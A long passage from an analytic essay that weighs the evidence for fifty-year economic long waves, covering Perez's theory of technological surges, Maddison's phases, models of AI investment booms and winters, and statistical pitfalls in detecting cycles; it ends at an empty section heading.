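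Perez gave the same answer when the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger asked her whether AI was the start of a sixth revolution, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still presents it as her view.

In her 2024 essay, Perez writes that the world is on the threshold of a golden age, but that reaching it depends on politics. She wants governments to reconnect finance with production and steer investment towards green technology. If they don't, she expects more inequality, populism and wasted innovation. She compares the situation to the 1930s and does not give a date for an AI crash.

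Commentators have been more willing to forecast a crash. The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025) uses Perez's history to explain why investors should be nervous about AI spending. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were due to spend $750 billion on data centres in 2025 and 2026. If Perez is right that AI belongs to the ICT revolution, a crash would be the third in that revolution, after those of 2000 and 2008. Her original theory has only one major crash per revolution, so it offers little guidance about a third.

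### Five cases and their exceptions

The ICT revolution shows how flexible the scheme's timing is. The 2002 book treated the dot-com crash as the turning point, with a golden age to follow. When the golden age didn't arrive, Perez extended the turning point to include the 2008 financial crisis. She wrote in 2019 that there had been two frenzies and still no golden age. Wladawsky-Berger repeatedly asked her when deployment would begin, and she kept replying that the necessary financial corrections had not yet happened.

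She has offered several reasons for the delay. In 2017 she suggested that people live longer, so the older generation takes longer to hand over power. In a 2022 blog post she gave six reasons, mainly China and a global financial system detached from production. All of these may be true, but she proposed them after the delay was apparent.

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, used the same theory in 2021 to suggest that the golden age had already happened, in the two decades after the dot-com crash, and that the ICT revolution was mature. He pointed to the spread of the internet and the strong returns from companies such as Apple and Amazon. Perez and Thompson agree on the order of the stages but disagree about which one the world is in, so knowing the order is not enough to identify the current stage.

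The third surge is another exception, which Perez calls a "peculiar case" because it was the first to involve globalization and because Germany and the United States were challenging Britain for the lead. There were several crashes during this surge, mostly outside the leading countries. Silverberg complained that Andrew Tylecote, another writer on long waves, showed "extreme virtuosity" in finding ad hoc explanations for whatever did not fit his scheme. Perez's explanations are open to the same complaint. Only three surges remain to support the standard sequence if the third and fifth are set aside as special.

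In a friendly review of Perez's *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, the physicist Bertrand Roehner (2003) warned that five cases cannot support firm conclusions about a mechanism with more than five adjustable features. He suggested adding revolutions within single industries, such as those that nylon and jet airliners brought about. These could help test Perez's claims about investors, but probably not her claims about institutions, which concern whole societies.

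The problem is worse because Perez chose her initiating events knowing what followed them. Even with hindsight, the choice can vary. She starts the fourth revolution with the Model T in 1908 in her book, but with Ford's assembly line in 1913 in her essay on AI.

Nuvolari doubts that the revolutions can be separated so neatly. He estimates that steam made up about 3 per cent of the value of Britain's plant, machinery and equipment in 1800, 8 per cent in 1830, 11 per cent in 1870 and 13 per cent in 1907. Its share was therefore still rising three decades into what Perez calls the age of steel and electricity. Nuvolari prefers a scheme of three longer industrial revolutions.

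Perez can reply that her surges overlap, and Freeman and Louçã accept that the full life of a revolution's technologies may exceed a century. But the longer the overlaps, the more freely a historian can choose where one revolution ends and another begins. Nuvolari also criticizes Freeman and his colleagues for never systematically measuring the mechanisms they propose, such as the extra investment a new technology supposedly triggers in other industries.

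### Checking the sequence step by step

The best defence of the theory is that historians can check each causal step separately. In a passage that Roehner quotes, Perez describes her work as "genuine experiments in regularity". When she found a possible part of the sequence in one revolution, she looked for it in the same phase of the others. She therefore has more to test than five booms and five crashes. For the railways, a historian could ask who financed the first lines, whether companies built more track than the economy could use, and whether governments then changed the rules. If established canal companies had paid for most of the early railways, that would count against Perez's mechanism even though a mania and a panic followed.

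These checks work only if historians identify the phases without using the events they are checking for. Perez says the collapse of the bubble is one of the few events that anyone can date precisely. But if a crash marks the end of installation by definition, finding that installation ends with a crash doesn't support the theory. A fairer test would date the phases by how widely firms had adopted the technologies, and then check whether the crash came when the theory predicts.

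Perez has taken different positions on whether such tests can show her model to be right or wrong. In 2004 she called for more research into whether it was valid, but also described it as a heuristic, an aid to exploring history. Perez and Murray Leach hold that nobody can judge theoretical frameworks of this kind correct or incorrect. That may be reasonable when a framework is used to organize history, but a forecaster needs to know what evidence would show it to be wrong.

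Her essay on AI makes one claim that events could contradict, which is that AI is unlikely to lead to fairer or more stable growth while financial markets remain unregulated and detached from production. If AI produced twenty years of fast growth in most people's incomes without a major change in financial regulation or redistribution, that would be strong evidence against her account of why golden ages happen. The absence of a golden age would not be strong evidence against it, because she makes golden ages depend on political choices.

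The claim that finance has to lead would also be refuted if the dominant companies of one revolution championed the next one's technology from the start and paid for it out of their own profits. If AI extends the ICT revolution, heavy spending on it by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta doesn't contradict the claim, because these companies are already among that revolution's leaders. The spending is harder to reconcile with Perez's theory if AI is a new revolution, because the theory leads us to expect the leaders of the old one to resist it.

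## The view that long swings are real but follow no cycle

Perez dropped the idea that long waves have a fixed length but kept their sequence of stages. Other economists accept only that growth speeds up and slows down for decades at a time. Some attribute each swing to its own historical causes, while others have built models in which one mechanism produces swings of irregular length. On either account, the date of the last boom is little help in predicting the date of the next.

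### Kuznets's objections to Schumpeter

Kuznets made three main objections in his 1940 review of Schumpeter's *Business Cycles*. The first was to the theory, which explained waves by the scarcity of people able to innovate. Kuznets replied that this scarcity doesn't explain why their innovations come in bunches. If imitators take over as soon as an innovation succeeds, the pioneer is free to start something new in another industry. Innovations would then come in a steady stream, and imitators would only make it larger.

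Kuznets considered whether the theory could be defended by supposing that inventions come in bunches, leaving entrepreneurs with nothing big to work on in between. He found this plausible for steam power or electricity, but not for the smaller innovations behind short business cycles. Even electricity may have come late only because engineers and investors were still busy with steam, in which case there was no gap between the two great opportunities.

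Kuznets also objected to how Schumpeter measured the waves. Schumpeter measured each one from the level that the economy would maintain through routine activity alone, which nobody can observe. He proposed to locate this level at inflection points, where a curve stops bending one way and starts bending the other, but this works only if the waves have a particular shape. He applied the method to only two series in the book and mostly judged the rest by looking at charts. He thought a chart of British, German and American pig iron consumption from about 1857 to 1913 showed all three of his cycles "very well". Kuznets saw no long wave in the British or German lines and two swings of about twenty years each in the American line.

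Kuznets thought the evidence failed two requirements for a cycle. Swings of similar length have to recur at about the same time in many parts of the economy, such as production, employment and trade, and someone has to explain why they recur. Most of Kondratieff's series were prices or values in current prices, so the price peaks of the Napoleonic Wars, the 1870s and the First World War dominated them. Wars or inventions could explain the recurrence only if they were themselves cyclical. Korotayev and Tsirel's work on world output, seventy years later, partly meets the first requirement, but the second is still unmet.

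Schumpeter had already conceded part of this. He denied that his model implied a constant period and, as Silverberg points out, wrote that the three-cycle scheme "does not follow from our model". Innovations differ in how long they take to prepare and absorb, so the model implied many overlapping fluctuations. Schumpeter chose three because he thought history showed them. But Maddison (2007), in *Fluctuations in the momentum of growth within the capitalist epoch*, notes that Juglar, after whom one of the three is named, never claimed to have found a nine-year rhythm. Juglar's French cycles lasted from 3 to 18 years.

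In a 1930 study of 59 series from several countries, Kuznets found long swings of his own, which he estimated lasted about 22 years in production and 23 in prices. Later economists named them Kuznets cycles, but he avoided the word "cycle" and regarded them as "specific, historical occurrences". Bernard, Gevorkyan and colleagues describe him in *Long-Wave Economic Cycles* as undecided about whether any regular mechanism produced the swings.

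The American economist Moses Abramovitz counted nine swings in the United States between 1814 and 1939. They averaged 14 years but ranged from 6 to 21. By 1968 he had concluded that the Kuznets cycle occurred only from 1840 to 1914. If he was right, even a real cycle can end without warning when the conditions behind it change.

### Maddison's phases of growth

Maddison compared sixteen rich countries and divided their history since 1820 into five phases instead of cycles. The growth rates in the table are averages across the countries, in per cent a year.

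| Phase | GDP | GDP per person | Exports | Events around the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 2.32 | 1.09 | 4.2 | Peace after the Napoleonic Wars |
| 1870–1913 | 2.56 | 1.42 | 3.9 | Unification of Germany and Italy, new regime in Japan, recovery from the American Civil War |
| 1913–1950 | 1.99 | 1.23 | 1.1 | First World War |
| 1950–1973 | 4.83 | 3.80 | 8.6 | End of post-war recovery, new rules for international cooperation |
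| 1973–2001 | 2.38 | 1.87 | 5.0 | Oil shock, collapse of fixed exchange rates |

In Maddison's account, a shock to the international system ends one phase, and governments then have to find policies that suit the new conditions. They may choose badly or take decades to learn. After 1973, for example, inflation led many governments to give up full employment as their main goal. They brought inflation down after 1983, but high unemployment persisted in much of western Europe. Maddison therefore gives policy mistakes and successes a larger role than most long-wave theorists do.

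Observers could have foreseen the causes of some shocks. Maddison, for instance, thought the post-war system of fixed exchange rates was inherently unstable. But when such a system breaks down usually depends on accidents. Kuznets had proposed that a theory of growth stages should ideally predict how long each stage has left to run. Maddison could not meet that condition, so he called his periods "phases" rather than stages. The four completed phases lasted 50, 43, 37 and 23 years.

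Maddison also checked some of the evidence for waves. The Belgian Marxist economist Ernest Mandel had described the years from the 1870s to the early 1890s as a "pronounced depression" and the next two decades as a "tempestuous increase" in activity. Mandel's figures for industrial output and world trade showed average growth rising from 2.7 to 4.0 per cent a year. Maddison used newer data for the same periods and found a much smaller rise, from 3.4 to 3.8 per cent. The world GDP figures that Korotayev and Tsirel used show a larger gap at about the same time, so the size of this swing depends heavily on which data are used.

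The Great Depression is another case where a wave chronology can mislead. Schumpeter thought depressions as severe as the one of 1929–32 occurred roughly every 55 years, and he cited the 1870s as the previous one. Maddison replied that American industrial production fell by 14.8 per cent in the 1870s and by 44.7 per cent after 1929.

Maddison's own scheme has weaknesses too. He chose his turning points by inspecting the data, so differences in growth between the phases are unsurprising. Apart from the boom of 1950–73, average GDP growth stayed between 2.0 and 2.6 per cent. He separates the other phases partly by their trade, unemployment, inflation and policies, but the growth figures alone are much better evidence for one exceptional boom than for five distinct phases. His approach could also explain any swing, because it allows each one its own cause.

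### How random innovations can produce long swings

Maddison's shocks mostly come from politics, war and failed institutions. In *Long waves and 'evolutionary chaos' in a simple Schumpeterian model*, Silverberg and Lehnert (1993) simulated an economy in which technology causes the long swings instead, even though innovations arrive neither on a schedule nor in clusters.

The innovations follow a Poisson process, which means the chance of a new one is the same every year, whatever happened before. They still arrive unevenly. If they average one every five years, about one decade in seven would have none, and about one in seven would have four or more.

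An innovation affects output only after firms build it into machinery. They invest in each type of machine in proportion to its profits, so a type that earns more than average gains a larger share of the capital stock. If s is a technology's share, r its profit rate and r̄ the average profit rate, the basic rule is

ds/dt = s(r − r̄).

A better technology can take decades to displace a worse one. If firms reinvest all their profits and the better technology's profit rate stays ten percentage points higher, its share takes 44 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. The share follows the same S-curve that Grubler and Nakicenovic fitted to canals and railways.

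Wages also link the technologies. They rise faster when employment is high, and in the long run they keep pace with productivity. Higher wages raise the cost of running old machines most, because old machines need more labour for the same output. Investment therefore moves to newer machines, which gradually replace the old ones.

Productivity grows fastest when a new technology is about halfway through replacing the old one, which can be decades after the innovation arrived. In the model, recent innovation has almost no correlation with current productivity growth but is a very good predictor of growth 20 to 30 years ahead. Slow replacement also smooths out the random arrival of innovations, so a lucky decade of innovation can lead to a long period of fast growth, and a poor decade can lead to a long period of slow growth.

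The simulated economy varies strongly over periods of 40 to 60 years without repeating at any fixed interval. Silverberg reports that this result holds when the model's settings are changed and when profits can influence the rate of innovation. Tests on the simulated data suggested that two to four main variables drove most of the movement. The irregularity therefore comes from feedback within the economy as well as from the random arrival of innovations.

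The model is good evidence that swings of about fifty years don't require innovations to cluster, although Silverberg's later counts suggest that real innovations do cluster somewhat, though not at regular intervals. The model is much weaker evidence about what caused the real swings, since a random walk could also have produced them. The delay of 20 to 30 years is a better test of the model's mechanism, because a random walk does not imply it.

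### Sterman's regular cycle

A 1985 model by John Sterman does produce a regular long cycle. It relies on Forrester's feedback loop, which Sterman called capital self-ordering, in which the industry that makes machines also buys them. Suppose it takes three machines to make one machine a year. To meet a lasting rise in orders of ten machines a year, the industry first has to make thirty for its own use. Producers can't tell how much of their demand comes from this temporary expansion, so they build too much. Orders then fall until the excess capacity wears out, and the process begins again.

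Mathematicians call such a pattern a limit cycle, a repeating path to which the system returns after a disturbance. Silverberg accepts that self-ordering happens but thinks the model exaggerates it. He argues that if a cycle this large and regular existed, economists would find it in the data with any method. Korotayev and Tsirel found only a faint long cycle in unaltered output data.

The objection is less forceful against a weaker version of the mechanism. In 1994 Sterman and Erik Mosekilde let the long cycle interact with shorter business cycles, which made the pattern more complex. Real data would be less likely to reveal such a cycle even if it existed, but its complexity would also make it harder to use for forecasting.

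### Chaotic booms in a network of technologies

Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, a paper from February, applied a model of booms and busts to AI. They represented technologies as points in a network, typically ten of them with about five links each. Four equations govern every technology:

- Supply grows in proportion to investment and shrinks at a constant percentage rate.
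- Demand grows towards the limit of the market, quickly at first and then more slowly, and falls as supply satisfies it.
- Investment grows with sales, which depend on supply multiplied by demand, and otherwise shrinks at a constant percentage rate.
- The limit of the market rises when demand for linked technologies is greater than demand for the technology itself, and it never falls.

The model without a network shows how too much investment can cause a cycle. If investors respond only weakly to sales, supply dies out. If they respond moderately, supply and demand settle at steady levels. If their response exceeds a threshold, which Roman and Bertolotti calculated exactly, supply overshoots demand. Sales then collapse, investment and supply fall, demand recovers, and the cycle repeats at regular intervals.

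Linking the technologies removes the regularity. Growth in one market raises the limits of others, so a boom can spread and attract more investment. Two simulations differed only in diffusion, the rate at which linked demand expands a market, which was five times higher in the second. The first economy settled down, while the second went through irregular booms and busts that generally grew larger. Networks with a few highly connected technologies became unstable at lower rates of investment or diffusion.

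In the unstable simulations, demand eventually collapsed to zero. The numerical calculation probably caused this, because under the published equations, demand that starts above zero never reaches zero. It can become extremely small, but sales and investment then nearly stop, supply shrinks and demand starts to grow again, so even a very deep winter would end.

Roman and Bertolotti chose the model's parameters to illustrate its behaviour rather than fitting them to data. They then compared the shapes of the resulting curves with records of microprocessors, language models and non-fungible tokens (NFTs), which are unique digital tokens that people trade as proof of ownership. The NFT data covered 6.1 million transactions between June 2017 and April 2021, and their sharp rises and falls resembled the unstable simulations. This is weak support, because many models can produce irregular booms.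 The comparison also can't separate the effects of investment from those of sales, because one parameter sets both how strongly sales attract investment and how quickly supply satisfies demand.

An AI winter is therefore one possible regime of the model, and it appears when the rate of investment or diffusion is high enough. To forecast one, a researcher would have to measure both rates for AI and work out how many years one unit of the model's time represents. Roman and Bertolotti did neither. They call the model "not predictive in a temporal sense" and describe a winter as plausible but not inevitable. They also accept that the winter of the 1980s had causes outside the model, including the limits of research methods at the time.

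Their policy advice is harder to derive from the model. They recommend open standards and knowledge-sharing to spread innovation more widely, but in the full model faster diffusion can cause the instability they want to prevent. They answer that openness helps if it also makes the network less dependent on a few dominant technologies or firms. That may be true, but the result then depends on whether the benefit of reduced dependence outweighs the destabilizing effect of faster diffusion.

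### What chaos and chance leave predictable

A chaotic system follows exact rules, with no randomness, but small differences in its starting point grow exponentially. When Roman and Bertolotti ran their model twice with starting demand that differed by only 0.01, the two paths soon separated. Short-term forecasts can still work in such a system, but better data extend their range only a little. If errors double every two years, an error of 1 per cent grows to 64 per cent in twelve years. Measuring the starting point ten times more accurately would delay the 64 per cent error by less than seven years.

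If innovations arrive at random at a constant rate, a long gap doesn't make the next one overdue, and better data wouldn't reveal its date. Forecasters could still predict some effects of innovations that had already arrived. If the delay in Silverberg and Lehnert's model were real, today's innovations would help them predict productivity growth in the 2050s, but would be almost useless for predicting next year's share prices.

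Economists already study fluctuations that don't recur at fixed intervals. The encyclopedia entry *Business Cycle* quotes a standard definition, associated with the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), that calls ordinary business cycles "recurrent but not periodic". Maddison reports that the NBER identified 28 American downturns between 1857 and 1978. They came about every four years on average, but the intervals ranged from two and a half to nine and a half years. Predicting each downturn by adding four years to the date of the last would often have given the wrong year. The record still supports a rough estimate that a new downturn begins in 23 per cent of years. Even this kind of estimate is very uncertain for long swings, because there have been so few of them.

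## Do output and price records contain a fifty-year cycle?

Common ways of analysing data, such as smoothing a series, removing a trend or working with a short record, can make chance movements look like cycles.

### Smoothing

In 1927 Kondratieff's colleague Eugen Slutsky took moving averages of random numbers from a public lottery. The result looked like a business cycle, as Pollock (2014) recounts in *Cycles, Syllogisms and Semantics*. Neighbouring averages resemble each other because they share most of their numbers. Two successive nine-year averages have eight years in common, so their correlation is 8/9 even if the yearly values are unrelated.

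If the noise is normally distributed and neighbouring values have a correlation of r, the series rises through its mean once every 2π/arccos(r) years on average. This is 4 years for unsmoothed noise, where r is 0, and about 13 years for a nine-year moving average, where r is 8/9.

Kondratieff smoothed his data with a nine-year moving average, which by itself could have turned noise into swings of about 13 years, but not 50. The average could still make slow movements look more regular than they were, because it removes a nine-year wave completely but keeps 95 per cent of the height of a fifty-year wave. Repeated smoothing is riskier because, as Silverberg notes, it can generate cycles of any length. Silverberg thinks this misled the geographer Brian Berry, who wrote in support of long waves.

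Kuznets's shorter swings may also be partly a product of data processing. Pollock reports that the econometrician Philip Howrey reached this conclusion in 1968 about long cycles that Kuznets had described in 1961. The economist Kufenko also found that cycles of this length were likely spurious, while ordinary business cycles passed the same test.

### Removing a trend

Detrending is a more serious problem for the long wave, because it can create cycles of the right length. Nelson and Kang (1981), in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series*, showed that when an analyst fits a straight line to a random walk, the residuals have a single spectral peak at 0.83 times the length of the sample, however long the sample is. A 60-year record would therefore tend to show a fifty-year cycle, and a 137-year record a 114-year cycle.

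The false cycle appears because fitting a least-squares line leaves residuals that average zero and have no linear trend. For both to be true, the data must cross the line at least twice, for example by starting above it, dipping below and ending above, which makes roughly one full wave over the length of the record.

Kondratieff often used more flexible trends, such as the cubic he fitted to 107 years of English government bond prices. A series must cross its fitted cubic at least four times, so the main false cycle left in a random walk tends to last about half the length of the record. For a 107-year record, that is 50 to 55 years. Kondratieff's dates for the bond series give a cycle of 52.8 years.

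The match is striking, but some evidence suggests that detrending was not the whole explanation. A false cycle created by detrending should be longer in longer records. *A Wavelet Investigation of Periodic Long Swings in the Economy* (Focacci, 2023) gives the lengths of 12 of Kondratieff's series. The six longest average 120 years, and Kondratieff's dates for them give an average cycle of 51.5 years. The six shortest average 74 years, and their average cycle is 44.7 years. The cycles are shorter in the shorter records, as expected, but the difference is much smaller than the difference in record length. The short records also begin after the price peak of 1814, so their average leaves out the longest interval between peaks. Kondratieff also took his published dates from the raw data, not the detrended residuals.

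Pollock objects to treating economies as random walks at all, because limits on production and resources hold back booms, while businesses and consumers push the economy out of slumps. He thinks the comparison with a random walk starts to fail once detrended data contain more than two or three major cycles, and Kondratieff's data contained only about two and a half.

Agreement between different series is also weaker evidence than it seems. According to *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, a straight line appears to explain about 44 per cent of the variation in a random walk that has no trend. After that line is removed, pairs of unrelated random walks tend to look correlated. Two unconnected countries can therefore appear to share a long wave.

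### Short records and smooth spectra

A fifty-year cycle would be hard to measure even if the trend were handled perfectly. The world GDP series that Korotayev and Tsirel analysed has 137 annual observations. One wave of 137 years fits into it exactly, as do two of 68.5 years, three of 45.7 and four of 34.3. The series contains little separate information about the lengths in between. A fifty-year wave would fit 2.7 times, so its strength would be spread mainly between the estimates for 68.5 and 45.7 years.

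Software can draw a smooth curve through these estimates and place a peak at 52 or 53 years, but this overstates the precision of the result. As a rough rule, an analyst can tell two waves apart only if one completes at least one more cycle than the other during the record. With 137 years of data, an analyst can therefore distinguish a 52.5-year wave only from waves shorter than 38 years or longer than 85.

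The economic historian Thomas Kuczynski analyzed world data for 1850–1976 in a 1978 study. Goldstein reports in *The Long Wave Debate 3*, a survey of earlier tests, that a sixty-year cycle accounted for between a sixth and a quarter of the variation in production and trade around their trends. Kuczynski could not rule out that the cycle was random.

Random peaks are especially likely to mislead because slow movements are strong in most economic series. In 1966 the econometrician Clive Granger described the typical spectrum of an economic variable. In Silverberg's summary, it is highest for the slowest movements and falls smoothly towards the fastest, without pronounced peaks. A random walk has a similar spectrum, about 24 times as high for fifty-year cycles as for ten-year ones. In a finite record, chance also adds bumps to the smooth curve.

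The result of a test therefore depends on the kind of noise the analyst compares the data with. White noise is equally strong at all cycle lengths, so slow movements in almost any economic series will look significant against it. They are much less likely to look significant against a random walk. Silverberg would take a peak seriously only if it were at least ten times higher than its surroundings and still appeared when the trend was removed in different ways. He suspects that researchers who reported long waves were reading too much into noise, and that they would find even longer waves in longer records.

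### Prices before and after 1930

Prices provide the best evidence for a long wave, because the records are long and, before the 1930s, prices had a less persistent upward trend than output. In 1982 the Dutch economist Casper van Ewijk published a spectral analysis of prices in Britain, France, Germany and the United States from 1770 to 1930. Goldstein reports that prices in all four countries had a spectral peak at around 50 to 60 years. The peaks were small compared with the margin of error, but they stayed in the same place when van Ewijk changed the settings of the analysis, and he considered them real traces of a long wave.

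When van Ewijk extended the data to 1977, he found "no trace" of the wave. He suggested that it might have changed after 1930, or that post-war inflation had made the series unsuitable for the method. Inflation could easily prevent spectral analysis from detecting a cycle, so the result doesn't prove that the cycle ended. But a forecast based on the cycle is sound only if the cycle continues, and the strongest evidence for it comes from a period that ended nearly a century ago.

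The four countries traded with one another and fought in some of the same wars, so they are not four independent tests either. American prices peaked in 1814, 1864 and 1920, all during or soon after major wars. The peaks were 50 and 56 years apart, which fits a long wave well, but three wars with that spacing would produce the same pattern. After these wars, Britain and the United States restored the link between their currencies and gold, which helped bring prices back down.

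Focacci used wavelets to search for the cycle in Kondratieff's original data. In five of the 12 series, all of them commodity prices or prices of government bonds, the strongest movements lasted between 32 and 64 years. In the other seven, which covered wages, trade and production, the strongest movements lasted more than 128 years. This fits the idea that the long wave was mainly in prices, but neither finding is strong. Focacci tested against white noise, so slow movements in prices can easily look significant. He also left the trends in the data, and some of the production records cover less than 70 years, so their apparent movements of more than 128 years are probably just growth.

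Older price records don't settle the question. Goldstein notes that the French economist Gaston Imbert dated waves back to 1495 and earlier by inspecting price records from several European countries. Jean-Yves Grenier's spectral analysis of French prices from 1500 to 1790 found no peak in the long-wave range. Both could be right if the swings were real but too irregular to produce a peak.

### Output

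In the 1920s, Kondratieff's critics doubted that the wave extended beyond prices. His Russian contemporary Dmitry Oparin found it in prices and long-term interest rates, but it disappeared from wages and foreign trade when he removed the effect of changing prices. Even Kondratieff found long waves in only 11 of the 21 production and consumption series he examined, according to a count Goldstein cites. In the 1940s, Walter Isard found no long wave in American iron, coal, lead or cotton.

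Later tests of output disagree. Van Ewijk analysed data from about 1800 onward on industrial production, national income, investment and trade in Britain, industrial production in France, and national income in the United States. He found "not even a trace of a long wave". Price movements also corresponded poorly to those in industrial production.

Bieshaar and Kleinknecht (1984), in *Kondratieff Long Waves In Aggregate Output?*, got results more favourable to long waves by using a less demanding test. They thought the available records were too short for spectral analysis, so they tested only whether growth was faster in the supposed upswings than in the adjacent downswings. They fitted connected straight lines to the logarithm of output, one for each phase, with each line's slope giving the average growth rate in that phase.

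Their main test used turning points from Ernest Mandel's chronology. They also ran a version with dates adjusted to each series, which gave the following growth rates, in per cent a year:

| Phase and approximate end | Belgium, industrial output | Sweden, GDP | World, industrial output without mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downswing to 1847 | 1.84 | No data | 3.87 |
| Upswing to early 1870s | 3.92 | 3.11 | 3.76 |
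| Downswing to 1883–91 | 1.15 | 2.02 | 2.98 |
| Upswing to 1910–13 | 3.22 | 3.41 | 3.82 |
| Downswing to 1935–50 | 0.23 | 2.24 | 2.54 |
| Upswing to 1971–75 | 3.93 | 4.46 | 5.51 |
| Downswing to 1980–82 | 1.07 | 1.38 | 2.44 |

Belgium fits the long-wave pattern throughout, and Sweden fits it from the start of its record in 1861. World output grew slightly faster in the downswing before 1847 than in the upswing that followed. In the main test, world, French, German and American output followed the pattern only from the 1890s, and British output followed it only from the interwar period.

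The test has two weaknesses. First, researchers had already chosen the turning points by looking at economic history, and Bieshaar and Kleinknecht moved Mandel's last one from the 1960s to 1974 because the original date fitted badly. Second, they corrected for the tendency of good years to follow good years and bad years to follow bad, but *Pitfalls* found that a standard correction of this kind only partly stops random walks from appearing to have trends. The growth differences since the 1890s are large enough to be worth explaining, but they cover less than two full waves. Bieshaar and Kleinknecht say that their test provides no evidence of "true cycles" and that the causes may have been unique.

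Arie van der Zwan, another Dutch economist, found no alternation between fast and slow growth in American manufacturing. His estimates of annual growth were 6.0 per cent for 1861–73, 5.4 per cent for 1874–94 and 5.3 per cent for 1896–1913, so growth was no faster in the supposed upswing after 1896 than in the downswing before it. Goldstein notes that six researchers who did find alternating growth all belonged to the same, mostly Marxist, school. Most of them chose separate turning points for each series, which makes the pattern easier to find.

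Tausch (2013), in *The hallmarks of crisis*, looked at GDP per person in about thirty countries. Cycles of around sixty years were clearest in Argentina, Canada and Russia. Eight other countries, including the United States, India and Belgium, showed some evidence of cycles longer than 35 years. For the rest, Tausch could not overturn earlier negative results. In a sample of about thirty countries, a few would probably show a long cycle by chance, and Russia's data start in 1885, so they cover only about two sixty-year cycles. It is also hard to see why waves caused by a world economic cycle would be clearest in these three countries.

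### Rainer Metz's change of view

The statistician and economic historian Rainer Metz's judgment is useful because he had worked for years on better ways to find long waves. In the 1980s he designed filters to separate slow trends from cycles of up to about sixty years, and he reported long waves in farm prices. Goldstein found that most of the dates Metz gave for these waves didn't match those of other researchers. Silverberg adds that the results changed with the period covered and the filter's cutoff points.

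Metz reached a different conclusion in a 2002 book on German GDP per person from 1850 to 1990. According to Diebolt's *Trend, Cycles and Chance*, Metz had come to treat large shocks as part of the explanation instead of filtering them out. In his model, the two world wars permanently changed the level of output, and the fast growth after 1949 was a temporary departure from a long-run equilibrium. He considered this incompatible with long waves.

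Metz argued that the available tests could not reliably distinguish a random walk in output from temporary movements around a fixed trend, and that researchers had to choose between the models partly on other grounds. His later paper *Do Kondratieff waves exist?* (2011) extended the analysis of shocks and breaks to British GDP per person from 1830 to 2006. *Méthodes de recherche sur les fluctuations longues*, which he wrote with two colleagues, concludes that whether long waves exist depends mainly on the statistical method.

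### What happens when researchers study yearly changes

Differencing, which replaces each value with its change from the year before, is one way to avoid the false cycles that detrending can create. The yearly changes in a random walk are pure noise, so no trend remains to remove. In *Critical Analysis of the Thesis for the Long Waves of Kondratiev*, published in the Sofia journal *Economic Studies*, Ivanov (2001) reanalyzed 14 of Kondratieff's series and concluded that all of them behaved like random walks and needed differencing. After differencing, only the shorter Kitchin and Juglar cycles remained, with no waves longer than 30 years.

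Supporters of long waves reply that differencing suppresses slow movements. If an eight-year cycle and a fifty-year wave each raise and lower output by 10 per cent, the eight-year cycle changes output by up to 7.7 percentage points a year and the fifty-year wave by up to 1.3. Variance is proportional to the square of these changes, so after differencing the long wave has only about one thirty-seventh the variance of the eight-year cycle. A real long wave could therefore easily go undetected among ordinary business cycles.

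*Investigating the Long Cycles of Capitalism with Spectral and Cross-Spectral Analysis* (Ozouni, Katrakylidis and Zarotiadis, 2015) shows how much the result depends on the way the trend is removed. It covers GDP per person in England, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden from 1850 to 2010. After a straight-line trend was removed, cycles of 29 to 86 years accounted for 50 to 53 per cent of the variation in every country. In growth rates, the same cycles accounted for only 3 to 8 per cent.

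Ozouni and colleagues believe the long waves are real and that growth rates hide them. But output per person grew roughly exponentially, as they acknowledge, and a straight line fits exponential growth badly. It leaves residuals that are high at both ends and low in the middle, which looks like a very long wave. This probably explains much of the result, and would also explain why six countries with different histories had almost the same percentage. Ozouni and colleagues also argue that calculating growth rates splits each cycle into two shorter ones, but the growth rate of a fifty-year wave still takes fifty years to repeat, although its swings are smaller.

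Their figures for growth rates allow a fairer test. If yearly growth were pure noise, each range of cycle lengths would have a predictable share of the variation:

| Cycle length | Share in the six countries | Share expected from pure noise |
|---|---|---|
| 29–86 years | 3–8% | 5% |
| 11–29 years | 13–21% | 11% |
| 2–11 years | 69–83% | 82% |

Long cycles have about the share expected by chance in every country except Italy, where their share is clearly higher, at 8 per cent. The share for swings of one to three decades is higher than expected in all six countries, so the data support these swings more than a fifty-year wave. Because differencing weakens slow movements, these figures cannot rule out a small long wave, but they give no positive evidence for one.

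### Testing models that already contain a cycle

An unobserved components model, such as the one Hecht used, doesn't require detrending or differencing the data first, steps that can remove a slow wave. Silverberg mentions a 1999 study in which Jonathan Goldstein (not the Goldstein who surveyed the earlier tests) applied such a model to several countries and found support for long waves that moved together.

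A model that includes a long cycle can be used to estimate the cycle's length and how quickly it fades. Those estimates alone are not evidence that the cycle exists, because the software will usually find some values that fit best even if the data came from a random walk. Metz also pointed out that models that don't account for large shocks overstate the cycles and understate changes in long-run growth. For example, the effects of a world war can be mistaken for part of a wave.

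A real test would compare the model with the same model without the long cycle. Including the cycle means estimating at least its length, its damping and the size of its shocks. These extra parameters will almost always improve the fit somewhat, so the improvement is evidence of a cycle only if it is larger than chance would produce. Standard significance tables don't apply to this comparison, because the cycle's length and damping are undefined in the model without it.

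Researchers can test for a fifty-year cycle by simulation. They would fit a model without a long cycle to the real data and use it to generate, say, 1,000 artificial records of the same length. They would then fit models with and without the cycle to each record. If fewer than 50 of the records showed as large an improvement in fit from adding the cycle as the real data do, that would be evidence for the cycle at the usual 5 per cent level. Both models should allow for sudden shocks such as wars. For a still harder test, researchers could estimate both models on data up to, say, 1913 and compare how well they predict the later data.

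*Cliometrics of Economic Cycles in France* (Diebolt, 2012) comes close to such a comparison. Diebolt used long-memory models, in which shocks can fade very slowly. These models can produce long swings without a regular cycle, but they can also include a cycle if the data support one. In French data on GDP, population and education for 1820–1996, Diebolt found no cycle near fifty years. The clearest cycle in GDP lasted about 13 years.

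However, a fifty-year cycle would have been hard to detect with this test. The model represents cycle length as cos(2π/n), where n is the number of years, and a value of 1 means no finite cycle. A fifty-year cycle has a value of 0.992, much closer to 1 than the 0.89 of a thirteen-year cycle. The French results favour long memory as an explanation of slow swings, but because of this difficulty they are weaker evidence against a small fifty-year cycle.

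### How much more data would settle it

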